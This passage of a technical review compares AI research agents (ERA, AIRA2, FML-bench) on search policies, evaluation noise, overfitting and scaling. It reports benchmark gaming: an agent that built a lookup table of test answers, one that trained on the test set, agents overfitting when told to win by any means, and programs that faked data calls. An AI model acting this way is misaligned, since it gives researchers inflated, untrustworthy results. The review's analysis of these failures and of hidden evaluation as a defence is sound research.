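Researchers can also put ideas into the prompt. To try a published method, they have Gemini read the paper and write a short description with a list of steps. They then start a new search with that text in the prompt. Other ideas came from Gemini Deep Research, which compiles reports from web searches, and from AI co-scientist, a Google system that generates hypotheses.

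To recombine ideas, the team takes the best programs from two finished searches and has Gemini explain how their principles differ. The team then adds the explanation to the prompt of a third search, with an instruction to build a hybrid that beats both. Each hybrid gets its own search, whereas crossover in AIRA-dojo merges two candidates in a single step.

Experts read the resulting programs and found that nearly all followed the requested idea, though sometimes only in form. One program that was supposed to use wastewater data to forecast COVID-19 made mock calls to a data service. Another simulated the outside data it needed.

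### Feedback against repeated sampling

The Kaggle benchmark has 16 practice competitions from 2023, all with tabular data. Aygün and colleagues compared ERA with a single call to the model, the best of 1,000 independent calls, and AIDE. They submitted the programs to Kaggle and averaged their percentile ranks on the public leaderboards. ERA did much better than the single call and the best of 1,000, and also beat AIDE. Adding general tips about winning Kaggle competitions to the prompt raised ERA's rank further.

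The conditions of the comparison with AIDE favor ERA. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the *Nature* referees' reports and the team's replies, some of the team spent about six months tuning the system on Kaggle competitions. The Kaggle prompt also calls for only a submission file, not a validation score, so the public leaderboard score probably guided the search. AIDE normally has to rely on its own validation score.

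A referee asked for a comparison with independent sampling at equal cost. The team added one on two scientific tasks, batch integration and flu forecasting, and gave ERA only 128 programs against 1,000 independent ones. Each figure is the best of three runs:

| Backbone | Batch integration, best of 1,000 | Batch integration, ERA | Flu error, best of 1,000 | Flu error, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | 106.55 | 93.07 |
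| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | 92.39 | 72.70 |

Higher scores are better for batch integration, and lower scores are better for flu. Scores typically vary between runs by about 0.01 on batch integration and about 1 on flu, so Claude's small gains could be noise, as could GPT-5's loss on batch integration. The two Gemini models and Mistral improved clearly on both tasks with about an eighth as many programs. This is good evidence that showing the model an earlier program and its score helps.

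It is not evidence that ERA's selection rule is better than a greedy one. Another referee asked what would have happened if the system had always extended the best or the latest program. In its replies, the team mentioned gains over greedy algorithms on Kaggle but gave no figures. It also said that ERA performed about as well as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent, in internal comparisons. This is all compatible with AIRA-dojo's finding that the search policy made little difference.

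### Combining single-cell data

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in individual cells. When researchers pool data from several labs, some of the differences between cells come from equipment and procedure rather than biology. Batch integration is meant to remove these technical differences, known as batch effects, and keep the biological ones.

The public benchmark OpenProblems scores integration methods with 13 metrics on each of six datasets, which total about 1.7 million cells, and averages the 78 results. Aygün and colleagues used these datasets only for the final test. They took 40,000 cells from a different dataset, used half to guide the searches, and used the other half to choose among three repeats of the same search. Each search ran 500 programs and took about seven hours.

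With no ideas in the prompt, ERA wrote a program that resembled and outscored ComBat, a statistical correction from 2007 that was the best published method on the leaderboard. The team then ran searches with summaries of nine published methods, and eight of the resulting programs beat the published version of the same method. The best was based on BBKNN, which finds each cell's nearest neighbors separately within every batch and then merges the lists. ERA's program applied ComBat first and scored 14% above ComBat alone. Adding the ComBat step to the published BBKNN code improved that too, which shows that the step was the source of the gain.

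However, published ideas often made the result worse. The team ran 11 basic searches: the nine above, one with another published method, and one with no idea. Six beat the leaderboard, including the one with no idea, so the other five did worse than ERA did without an idea. Kenia and colleagues had also found that descriptions of winning methods often failed to help agents in medical imaging. The ideas were still useful because they produced very different searches, and the team could keep the best.

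Pairing the 11 programs gave 55 hybrids, of which 24 beat both parents and 22 beat only one. Across all sources of ideas, 40 of 87 methods beat the leaderboard, including 29 of the 55 hybrids but only one of the 12 ideas from AI co-scientist. At 500 programs per search and eight minutes per program, 87 searches take about 5,800 hours on an Nvidia T4, an older and fairly slow GPU.

Some programs failed on the larger datasets. The searches used 20,000 cells at a time, but a benchmark dataset can have more than 300,000, and the score did not account for memory use. One of the three BBKNN searches produced a program that completed only 30 of the 78 measurements.

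### Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates a hub to which expert teams submit weekly forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories. Each forecast covers the current week and the next three, and gives a range of likely outcomes. The weighted interval score penalizes ranges that are too wide or that miss the real figure, so lower is better. The standard to beat is the hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts.

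Aygün and colleagues reconstructed the 2024–25 season. For each two-week period, they ran a new search of 2,000 programs, chose the program that did best over six earlier weeks, and tested it on the weeks that followed. ERA's average score was 26, about 10% better than the ensemble's 29 (lower is better).

ERA had an unfair advantage in this test. Reported admissions can change after publication, and ERA's searches used the figures as they stood on May 1, 2025, while the human teams had only the figures available each week. The paper acknowledges the difference but doesn't estimate how much of the 10% it explains.

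A second comparison covered forecasts from three weeks in April 2025. ERA's program from the season-long test scored 14.39, worse than the ensemble's 12.85. The best hybrid, which combined a model of how the disease spreads with a forecast built from seasonal averages, scored 11.63. Its lead is probably somewhat inflated because it was the best of dozens of ERA programs on only three weeks of forecasts, though it had also come second on the six validation weeks. Fourteen ERA programs beat the ensemble, ten of them hybrids.

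Results from the following season are more convincing. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts had the best season-long average on the CDC's public leaderboards for flu, COVID-19 and the respiratory virus RSV. By then the team was using one program per disease instead of searching for a new one every two weeks.

### Steps and plateaus

Aygün and colleagues plot the best score so far against the number of programs tried. The curves stay flat for long stretches and jump when a program contains a useful new idea. In the best BBKNN search, the ComBat step first appeared in attempt 429 of 500, so stopping at 400 would have missed it.

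The shape alone says little, because a record of the best score can only stay level or rise. If the programs were independent draws from one distribution, the *n*th would set a new record with probability 1/*n*, and the expected number of records after *n* programs would be

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58.$$

That comes to about 6.8 records in the first 500 programs and 0.7 more in the next 500. ERA's programs build on one another, so it can do better than this, as the comparison with 1,000 independent calls shows. But its jumps in score also become smaller, and the score levels off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

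Changing the search can then help more than extending it. On GIFT-Eval, a time-series forecasting benchmark, the team searched for a single program to handle all 97 datasets. The first search reached an error of 0.82, where 1 is the error of a simple seasonal forecast. The team then let the program choose among ten preset configurations and suggested a software library of public holidays, and the error fell to 0.77. A further search of 500 programs lowered it to 0.734. Some of the total gain therefore came from people's suggestions, not just from searching more programs.

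### Slow scores and wrong scores

A search of this size is practical only if each program can be scored quickly. A COVID-19 program took 1.2 minutes to run on a CPU, but a program that predicts activity in a zebrafish's brain took 192 minutes on a GPU, so running 300 such programs would take about 960 GPU-hours. If every score required a laboratory experiment, hundreds of attempts would usually be infeasible.

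The score also has to measure what the researchers care about, and a public leaderboard's score may not. One referee pointed out that the cell types in the batch-integration benchmark come from earlier computer models, not from a clear ground truth. The referee also argued that methods that even out differences between patients are probably removing real biology. If so, a method could rank higher by deleting information that biologists need.

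The GIFT-Eval comparison used leaderboard standings from May 18, 2025, which later went out of date. The benchmark's maintainers corrected its data and scoring in July, and in August they changed a category because test data had leaked into the training of some competing models. After a referee objected, the team withdrew its claim to the state of the art in time-series forecasting.

A program can make accurate predictions while having the mechanism wrong. A follow-up project used a simulated zebrafish whose true neural circuit was known. An unconstrained search found programs that predicted activity through statistical shortcuts, and it recovered the real mechanism only after the researchers supplied the wiring diagram.

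To guard against cheating, the team keeps the test data away from the search and has people read the winning code. The team released a reference version of the search algorithm, but one referee complained in the *Peer Review File* that it lacked the prompts, grading code and recombination steps outsiders would need to repeat the experiments.

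## AIRA2: parallel workers, hidden evaluation and a scaling law

AIRA2, the successor to AIRA-dojo, no longer lets programs compute their own scores. Outside code scores them, as in Google's scientific projects, and it uses labels the agent never sees. AIRA2 also runs eight workers at once instead of one and replaces single-prompt operators with agents that work in several steps.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions. Their main metric was percentile rank, the percentage of human leaderboard entries that a submission beats, which also reflects progress short of a medal. With Gemini 3 Pro as the backbone, AIRA2 averaged 71.8 after 24 hours on eight GPUs. AIRA-dojo averaged 39.5 with the same backbone and time, but on one GPU.

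### Eight workers, one population

Each worker has its own Nvidia H200 GPU, and the scaffold keeps all scored programs in one shared population. Whenever a worker finishes a program, the scaffold adds it to the population, picks a new parent and gives the worker its next job, so no worker waits for another. Suppose one of eight workers has a program that takes four hours, while the other workers' programs take an hour each. A scaffold that works in rounds would finish eight programs in four hours. AIRA2 could finish 29, because the other seven workers would start a new program every hour.

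The scaffold picks parents by rank. If the population holds *n* programs and program *i* has rank *rᵢ*, with 1 for the best, the usual form of such a rule gives it a weight *wᵢ*, and its probability *pᵢ* is its share of the total weight:

$$w_i = (n + 1 - r_i)^{1/T}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \cdots + w_n}.$$

The temperature *T* sets how strongly the rule favors good programs. AIRA2 uses 0.2, which makes each weight a fifth power. Among ten programs, the best then has a 45% chance of becoming the next parent, the second-best 27% and the third 15%, while the bottom five share 2%. A temperature near zero would make the search greedy. The scaffold uses crossover 15% of the time, giving the worker two parents to combine.

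AIDE's operators call the backbone once per candidate. Each AIRA2 worker is a ReAct agent, so it can inspect the data, run code, read any errors and try again before it submits a program.

One run benefited from both changes in a chemistry competition on predicting the strength of magnetic interactions between atoms. A program with eight neural networks had scored well. The next program added a second quantity for the networks to predict, and its score fell. Greedy search would have gone back to the better program, but AIRA2 continued from the worse one. The agent found in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of a nine-hour limit and that the error was still falling. It trained a larger network for longer and reached bronze. Crossover with a much weaker program, which prepared the data more efficiently, then raised the result to silver and eventually gold.

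### Taking the scoring away from the agent

Hambardzumyan and colleagues call their scoring method Hidden Consistent Evaluation. They divide each competition's labelled data once, before the run starts:

- The agent trains its models on 80% of the data, with the labels.
- The scaffold scores every program on a search split of 10%. The agent sees the scores but not the labels, and the scores determine the ranks.
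- The scaffold picks the final program by its score on a selection split, the last 10%. The agent sees neither the labels nor the scores.

The grade still comes from the competition's test data. AIRA2 doesn't retrain the chosen program on the reserved 20%, so it competes with less training data than the human entrants had. Someone also has to prepare the splits for each new task, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that an agent could do this. *FML-bench* enforces a related separation for all the agents it compares. They see only validation scores, and the framework runs a single test evaluation at the end.

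In a run without such protection, a bug gave one program a perfect score. The competition task is to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether they tied. The program stored the true outcomes as words but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, whatever the predictions were. No other program could beat that score, so a greedy search would have kept refining this one until time ran out.

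Bugs like this become more damaging the longer a search runs. If one program in 200 reported a false perfect score, the chance of at least one false score would be 39% after 100 programs and 92% after 500. Performance would then level off or fall even if no agent had tuned its programs to the validation data.

### How noisy scores mislead a search

Correct scores can also mislead, because a long search favors lucky candidates as well as good ones. An accuracy of 85% measured on 5,100 rows has a standard error of about 0.005. Among 100 equally good candidates, the top scorer would then look about 0.0125 better than it is.

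Real candidates also differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much of a winner's lead is real. If true quality varies with standard deviation *s*, and each score has separate noise with standard deviation *e*, the best-scoring of *K* candidates has on average

$$\text{real lead} = \kappa_K \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \kappa_K \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

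The lead is relative to the average candidate, and *κ* is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws: 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.5 for 100. Noisy scores reduce a search's real progress while making its progress appear greater. With 100 candidates and *s* at 0.005, a search with perfect scores would select a program 0.0125 better than average. If the noise is as large as the differences in quality, the real lead falls to 0.0089. With three times as much noise, it falls to 0.0040, while the measured lead grows to 0.040.

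Scoring all programs on the same rows removes some of this noise without adding rows. Luck that affects two programs equally cancels out, so only the rows that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If two programs with accuracies near 85% differ in this way on 6% of 5,000 rows, the noise in their accuracy difference is about 0.0035. The noise would be 0.0071 if each program were scored on its own 5,000 rows.

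Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where small language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 validation questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Ordinary model selection loses much less. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measures how far the test accuracy of the model with the best validation score falls below the best test accuracy among all the models tried. Across 58 classification datasets, the difference was 0.11 percentage points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80. A difference of 0.27 points can still change a rank by many places on a crowded Kaggle leaderboard, but noise of this size alone seems unlikely to ruin a search.

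### What each part contributed

To measure the value of each part, Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed one at a time. All the versions below use Gemini 3 Pro, with three runs per competition, and the figures are average percentile ranks:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Single-prompt operators | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
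| Independent attempts, no shared population | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Programs report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Four workers | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. Much of that error comes from differences in difficulty among the 30 competitions. All the versions were tested on the same competitions, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the standard error suggests.

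Hidden evaluation had the largest effect of the three design changes, adding 15 points after 24 hours and almost 20 after 72. At 24 hours, eight workers that reported their own scores did exactly as well as one worker with hidden evaluation, so the seven extra H200s only made up for the worse scoring.

Multi-step workers helped most at the start. Their advantage over single-prompt operators shrank from 5.5 points at three hours to 2.3 at 72, a gap small enough to be noise. A single-prompt operator can't fix its own mistakes within a job, but the scaffold passes the program's output to the next job, so the search eventually reaches a similar score.

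The shared population became more valuable with time. Without it, workers started every program from scratch with no memory of earlier ones, and the scaffold kept the best. Removing it lowered the score by 5.2 points at three hours and 10.8 at 72 hours. By then, eight workers making independent attempts were barely ahead of a single worker that could build on its earlier programs. On RE-Bench in 2024, by contrast, many short restarts had beaten one long run.

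This is good evidence for building on earlier programs, but not for this way of choosing them, because it was the only one tested. Brilliantov and colleagues later found that search had no clear benefit over starting fresh when a coding agent did the work.

### Was the earlier decline overfitting?

Toledo and colleagues found that their agents lost 9 to 13 points of medal rate by choosing solutions by validation score, and attributed the loss to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead attribute it to evaluation noise, which they define broadly to include lucky data splits and scoring bugs.

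When programs reported their own scores, AIRA2 also stopped improving. With hidden evaluation, it kept improving for 72 hours and stayed within about 4 percentile points of oracle selection. In a third test, AIRA2 chose the winning program by its score on the search split instead of the selection split. If the search had adapted to quirks of the search split, this method should have done worse over time. It did almost as well as choosing by the selection split, and its test performance kept rising.

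The last step is convincing for AIRA2 but much less so for the earlier agents, which had the validation labels that AIRA2's workers don't. Hiding the labels removes the opportunity to overfit, and fixing the split removes the noise. Because AIRA2 makes both changes at once, the experiment can't show whether overfitting or noise had held AIRA-dojo back.

An independent experiment separates the two better. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude Opus improve models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. When the agent saw only scores from a hidden validation set, its validation and test results stayed close on all eight, even after up to several hundred attempts. The researchers then gave the agent the validation data and told it to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more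 than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples.

So agents can overfit badly when they have the labels. But Bertran and colleagues deliberately made overfitting easy, with an aggressive prompt and, on several tasks, small validation sets or corrupted labels. AIDE and AIRA-dojo used ordinary prompts, and it's unclear how often their programs overfit in a similar way.

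Bertran and colleagues also explain why scores alone give an agent little to overfit to. In one version of their experiment, the agent learns only whether each new model beats the best so far. Within 50 submissions, the seventh improvement can come after at most about 14 million different sequences of answers, so the agent can arrive at no more than 14 million different models. That sounds like a lot, but the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm:

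$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*N* is the number of possible sequences, *n* the number of validation examples, and *δ* the accepted chance of error, which is 0.05 divided among the seven improvements. With 5,000 examples, *ε* is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. The agent did at least as well with these yes-or-no answers as with full scores. AIRA2 returns full scores, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. The validation sets in this study also had at least 5,000 examples, whereas a competition with 3,000 labelled rows leaves only 300 in each of AIRA2's hidden splits.

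Part of the disagreement is over what counts as overfitting. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call it "overtuning" when a search replaces a good configuration with one that has a better validation score but is really worse. They treat this as a form of overfitting that noise alone can cause. They reanalyzed a large number of published tuning runs. Among those where tuning had found a measurable improvement, about 60% showed no overtuning, but in about 10% it wiped out the whole gain or more. If overtuning counts as overfitting, Hambardzumyan and colleagues have explained the overfitting rather than ruled it out. Their narrower claim, that the agents were not memorizing data, can still be right.

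Older tuning research also casts doubt on the idea that changing splits caused the harm. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Lévesque, who tuned one type of model on 118 datasets. Drawing a new split for each configuration improved the final results, and holding out a separate set for the final choice made them worse. AIRA2 instead fixes the split and holds out a separate set for the final choice. The results probably differ because Lévesque scored every configuration with the same correct code. When an agent writes the scoring code for each program, some programs will contain bugs, and others will use a flawed validation design, such as validating on random hours in the bicycle task.

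The timing of the gains also suggests that bad scoring code matters more than gradual adaptation to the validation data. Hidden evaluation already added 16.5 points after three hours, compared with 15.0 after 24 and 19.7 after 72. If slow adaptation were the main problem, most of the difference should have appeared late. The self-reported version's drop from 56.8 to 56.3 is also well within the noise. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not run an experiment that scored every program with correct outside code but on a new random split each time, which would show how much the fixed split adds.

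### Answers from the internet

Hiding labels from the agent doesn't help if the answers are public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, where it beat the best published result on 11. After reading the code behind those 11 results, they accepted only six.

On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset, built a table of questions and answers, and looked up the test questions in it. It scored a perfect 1.0, while the best published score was 0.78. On a task about what pronouns refer to, it trained on a public validation file that was the benchmark's test set. The other three cases are milder. On a programming task, the agent used a model that had probably been trained on the problems. On two sentence-comparison tasks, it chose models that other people had already trained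 on nearly the same task.

Four of the six accepted results are predictions of molecular properties, for which the agent trained its models from scratch. Each result is the best of three or four runs. On the ride-share demand forecast, only one of the three runs beat the published result.

Three of the 30 Kaggle competitions, on kidney images, smartphone positioning and gesture recognition, are among those that Chan and colleagues list as leaky. On the smartphone task, AIRA2 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged the 37th percentile after 24 hours, with an interval from 5 to 100. With three runs, this suggests that one reached the top of the leaderboard while the other two stayed near the bottom. The top run may have found the leak, although a real breakthrough would produce the same pattern. The leaks make little difference to the overall result, since excluding these three competitions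 would raise the average only from 81.5 to about 82.

Bertran and colleagues offer a low-compute test for gains of this kind. They had one agent summarize a winning strategy in at most 128 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation data. If the fresh agent scored clearly below the original, they flagged the result. The test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. It would probably also catch the lookup table, since 128 tokens can't hold the answers, but only if the fresh agent couldn't download the dataset itself.

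### A formula for workers and hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted one formula to the results for one, two, four and eight workers. It gives the percentile rank *P* for *N* workers after *t* hours:

$$P = 100 \cdot \frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973 \cdot \log(2.631\,t + 1) \cdot \log(4.854\,N + 1).$$

The published constants fit if the logarithms are to base 10. For one worker and 24 hours, the first logarithm is log 64.1, or 1.81, and the second is log 5.85, or 0.77. That makes *g* 1.35 and *P* 57.4, and the observed figure is 56.8. The other combinations work out as follows:

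| Workers | Hours | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| 1 | 24 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 72 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 54.7 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 24 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| 4 | 72 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 59.6 | 59.9 |
| 8 | 24 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| 8 | 72 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

The fit is close, with an *R*² of 0.98 over the full time curves. But the formula predicts that eight workers will be about 4 points ahead of four at both 24 and 72 hours, and in the experiment they were level. The last four GPUs may not have improved results after the first day.

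For a fixed budget of *C* GPU-hours, the formula is highest at

$$N^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2.631\,C}{4.854}}, \qquad t^{*} = \frac{C}{N^{*}}.$$

For a budget of 24 GPU-hours, it is best to run about four workers for six hours, and doubling the budget multiplies the best number of workers by 1.4. The choice isn't critical, since the formula gives 61 for four workers, 60 for eight workers over three hours and 57 for one worker over a whole day. The single worker surprisingly comes last, even though it can build every program on all the earlier ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think parallel workers explore more varied programs and so are less likely to get stuck in a local optimum.

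The formula is a poor guide far outside the tested range. Its shape was chosen so that *P* approaches 100 with unlimited workers or time, but on some competitions AIRA2 hardly improved. In a competition about toxic comments, it was at the 8th percentile after three hours and still there after 72. Even if the formula held, eight workers would need about 26 years to reach a *P* of 90.

Changing the backbone model helped far more. AIRA2 reached 81.5 in 24 hours with Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the formula, Gemini 3 Pro would need almost 11 days to match that. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain from longer searches or newer models may come from recalling Kaggle solutions posted online.

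The AIRA2 paper uses the newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to test whether the formula transfers. It keeps the constant 4.854, which governs the benefit of extra workers, because that constant should depend on the scaffold rather than the backbone. It refits the other two constants to the new model's results with one and two workers, changing them from 0.973 to 2.673 and from 2.631 to 0.481, and then predicts the results for eight workers.

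The typical error was 3.6 percentile points. The prediction was close at 24 hours (82.4 against an observed 81.5), but too low at three hours (62.4 against 71.7) and too high at 72 hours (86.9 against 83.1). The refitted formula therefore predicts 24 points of growth between three and 72 hours, about twice the observed 11. A lab could use this method for a rough estimate of what eight workers will achieve in a day, but a result from one new backbone in the same family is weak evidence that the constant is a property of the scaffold.

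### Eight GPUs against one

AIRA2 had eight H200s, while most of the agents it outranked had one GPU and a few had two. The A10 in MLE-bench's standard set-up has 24 GB of memory, against the H200's 141. The ranking also depends on the measure. These are the results on the 30 competitions:

| Agent | Backbone | GPU-hours | Percentile rank | Medal rate | Gold medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2, 24 hours | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 192 | 81.5 | 72.2% | 41.1% |
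| AIRA2, 3 hours | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 71.7 | 54.4% | 28.9% |
| CobraAgent, 24 hours | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash | 24 | 72.7 | 78.9% | 16.7% |
| AIRA2, 24 hours | Gemini 3 Pro | 192 | 71.8 | 57.8% | 32.2% |
| MLEvolve, 24 hours | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 64.1 | 57.8% | 22.2% |

CobraAgent comes from Dalpha, a startup that builds AI systems for commerce brands. It won more medals than AIRA2 in the same 24 hours despite its lower percentile rank. This can happen if an agent reliably finishes just above the bronze threshold but does very badly when it misses. For example, an agent that finishes at the 91st percentile in eight large competitions and at the bottom in two wins eight medals with an average percentile of 73. An agent that finishes at the 98th percentile in seven and the 45th in three wins seven medals with an average of 82. AIRA2's much higher share of gold medals fits this explanation.

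At equal GPU-hours, AIRA2 loses its lead in percentile rank. After three hours, its eight workers had used as many GPU-hours as CobraAgent used in a day, and AIRA2 trailed CobraAgent by one point in percentile rank and 24 points in medal rate. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AIRA2, because its developers did not design it for efficiency and three hours is too short for some competitions, however many GPUs are available. With Gemini 3 Pro, AIRA2 used eight times as many GPU-hours as MLEvolve but only matched its medal rate.

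CobraAgent's results also weaken the case that agents need hidden evaluation. According to Dalpha's *Cobra Agent*, it won medals in 79.1% of attempts across all 75 competitions, running on either an A100 or an RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card. It chose its submissions using only its own validation checks. AIRA2's workers did badly when they scored themselves, but an agent that handles its validation data carefully can apparently avoid most of that drop in performance.

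## FML-bench: six search strategies with the same model and tools

The AIRA2 experiments tested only one rule for choosing which program to build on. The May 2026 version of *FML-bench* compares six agents that make this choice in different ways. All six use OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the same code editor, and the same software for running experiments. A simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search, and an agent using Monte Carlo tree search came last.

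### Tasks and controls

The 18 tasks cover ten areas of machine-learning research, including privacy, fairness, learning from few examples and making a model forget part of its training data. The agent starts from a published method in a working codebase and tries to improve it. In one task, the color of a handwritten digit is usually linked to which digit it is, and the agent has to raise accuracy on images where that link is reversed.

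Each agent has 100 steps per task. A step is one run of the validation command, which takes up to 40 minutes on one GPU. Calls to the backbone model don't count as steps, so an agent can make any number of them between steps. Six agents, 18 tasks and three rounds make 324 full runs, which averaged about 30 hours each, or roughly 9,600 hours in total.

The agents can't edit the scoring code, and the shared software picks the final candidate by validation score. This rules out the faulty self-reported scores that complicated the AIRA-dojo results, though a candidate can still be picked because of a lucky validation score.

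FML-bench also replaced each agent's own code editor with a shared one, which makes one call to the backbone model per edit and can't try out the code first. It removed extras such as literature search and automated review of plots. The scores are therefore for stripped-down versions of the agents, which may do better in their original form. Each agent kept its own prompts and memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the search policy. In AIRA-dojo, the operators had mattered much more than the policy.

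Zhengyao Jiang, the lead author of AIDE, is a co-author of the study. AIDE finished third.

### The two leaders

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released Autoresearch in March 2026. *Rehearse* (2026) describes the original loop, which edits a training script, runs one training job and keeps the edit only if the score improves. Ferreira and colleagues used Autoresearch as the code-editing method in their comparison with classical optimizers. In Karpathy's version, a coding agent follows written instructions, while the FML-bench version runs the loop as a fixed program. The FML-bench version stores only the current best candidate and discards any edit that doesn't raise the validation score. If an edit crashes, the agent makes a limited number of repairs.

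The AI Scientist v2, Sakana AI's paper-writing system, is far more elaborate. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) divides the tree search into four stages, and the best candidate from each stage becomes the root of the next. In FML-bench, the system spends 10 steps on a basic implementation, 20 on tuning settings, 50 on new ideas and 20 on ablations, which change or remove parts of the method to see which parts matter. The backbone also keeps a journal of what has worked and failed, and the scaffold adds a summary of this journal to the prompts for new code.

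In the original system, a language model judges which candidate is best, partly from training curves and plots. The FML-bench version uses only the validation score and always extends the highest-scoring candidate in the current stage, so its tree search is greedy within each stage. AIDE also improves its best candidate, which means all three of the highest-ranked agents do this. The other three spread their steps more widely.

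### A near tie

To average over tasks with different metrics, the researchers normalize each test score *x*:

$$\text{improvement} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{x - x_{\text{baseline}}}{|x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{worst}}|}\right).$$

The best and worst values are the theoretical limits of the metric, such as 1 and 0 for accuracy. The numerator changes sign if lower is better. On the colored-digit task, the baseline's accuracy is 0.287, so an accuracy of 0.532 counts as an improvement of 0.245. A result worse than the baseline counts as zero.

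| Agent | Search | Mean improvement | First improvement (average step) | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | staged best-first tree | 0.193 | 16.5 | 1.4 million |
| Autoresearch | greedy, one candidate | 0.192 | 9.2 | 1.7 million |
| AIDE | greedy tree with repairs | 0.178 | 10.6 | 1.7 million |
| OpenEvolve | several evolving populations | 0.151 | 15.1 | 0.9 million |
| The AI Scientist v1 | separate chain for each idea | 0.132 | 12.8 | 2.3 million |
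| AIRA-dojo's MCTS agent | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 15.6 | 1.1 million |

An agent's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other agents in which it has the strictly better test score. The AI Scientist v2 had a win rate of 58.5%, and Autoresearch had 57.4%.

The mean combines scores on different scales. Three tasks have metrics with no natural worst value, so the researchers used the baseline as the worst value, and an agent that removes all the error scores 1. One of these, the forgetting task, accounts for more than a quarter of The AI Scientist v2's total. By contrast, a fairness task allows an improvement of at most 0.173, and all six agents scored between 0.152 and 0.173. The leaders remain nearly tied without the three tasks that use the baseline as the worst value, averaging 0.161 and 0.162, with Autoresearch slightly ahead.

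*FML-bench* places both leaders "well above the remaining four agents", but this claim is too strong for AIDE. The spread between rounds implies a standard error of about 0.01 for each agent's mean, so AIDE's deficit of about 0.015 could be due to chance. These differences are also sensitive to single runs. On a task about learning new digits without forgetting old ones, The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.727 in its best round, and that one run contributes 0.013 to its overall mean.

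The MCTS agent's last place is more certain, although about half its deficit to Autoresearch comes from one privacy task, where it scored 0.011 against Autoresearch's 0.575. It also had by far the lowest win rate in a later comparison of seven agents, at 28.4%. The small budget may be part of the reason. If the agent creates five children at a time, as AIRA-dojo does by default, 100 steps allow only about 20 choices of where to search next. It made about a third of its validation gains in the second half of its runs, so it might have caught up somewhat with more steps.

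MCTS has done better elsewhere. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) compares it with greedy search on 42 tasks that involve writing fast GPU programs, using the same amount of compute for both. The programs found by MCTS had a 26% higher average speedup, and the advantage was largest where a good solution needed several steps and greedy search settled too early.

### Dense and sparse opportunities

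*FML-bench* gives a similar explanation for its results. If many small edits improve the score, a greedy agent can make them one after another, while a broader search spends steps on weaker candidates. If few edits help, the greedy agent may need a change that lowers the score before later edits raise it, but it rejects every such change. An agent with several branches has a better chance of reaching the later improvement.

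To test this, the researchers measured each task's density of improvement opportunities:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k \text{improvement}_k}{\sum_k d_k / d_{\max}}.$$

The sums cover the steps whose validation score beat the baseline. A neural network maps each program to a point in space, *d_k* is the distance between the original code and the code at step *k*, and *d*_max is the largest such distance in the run. The measure is high when small changes to the code bring large gains. Splitting the tasks at the median gives nine dense and nine sparse ones. The table includes AdaptiveSearch, an agent the researchers built afterwards.

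| Agent | Mean, dense tasks | Mean, sparse tasks | Win rate among seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | 0.345 | 0.071 | 58.6% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.318 | 0.067 | 56.2% |
| Autoresearch | 0.349 | 0.035 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | 0.300 | 0.056 | 49.4% |
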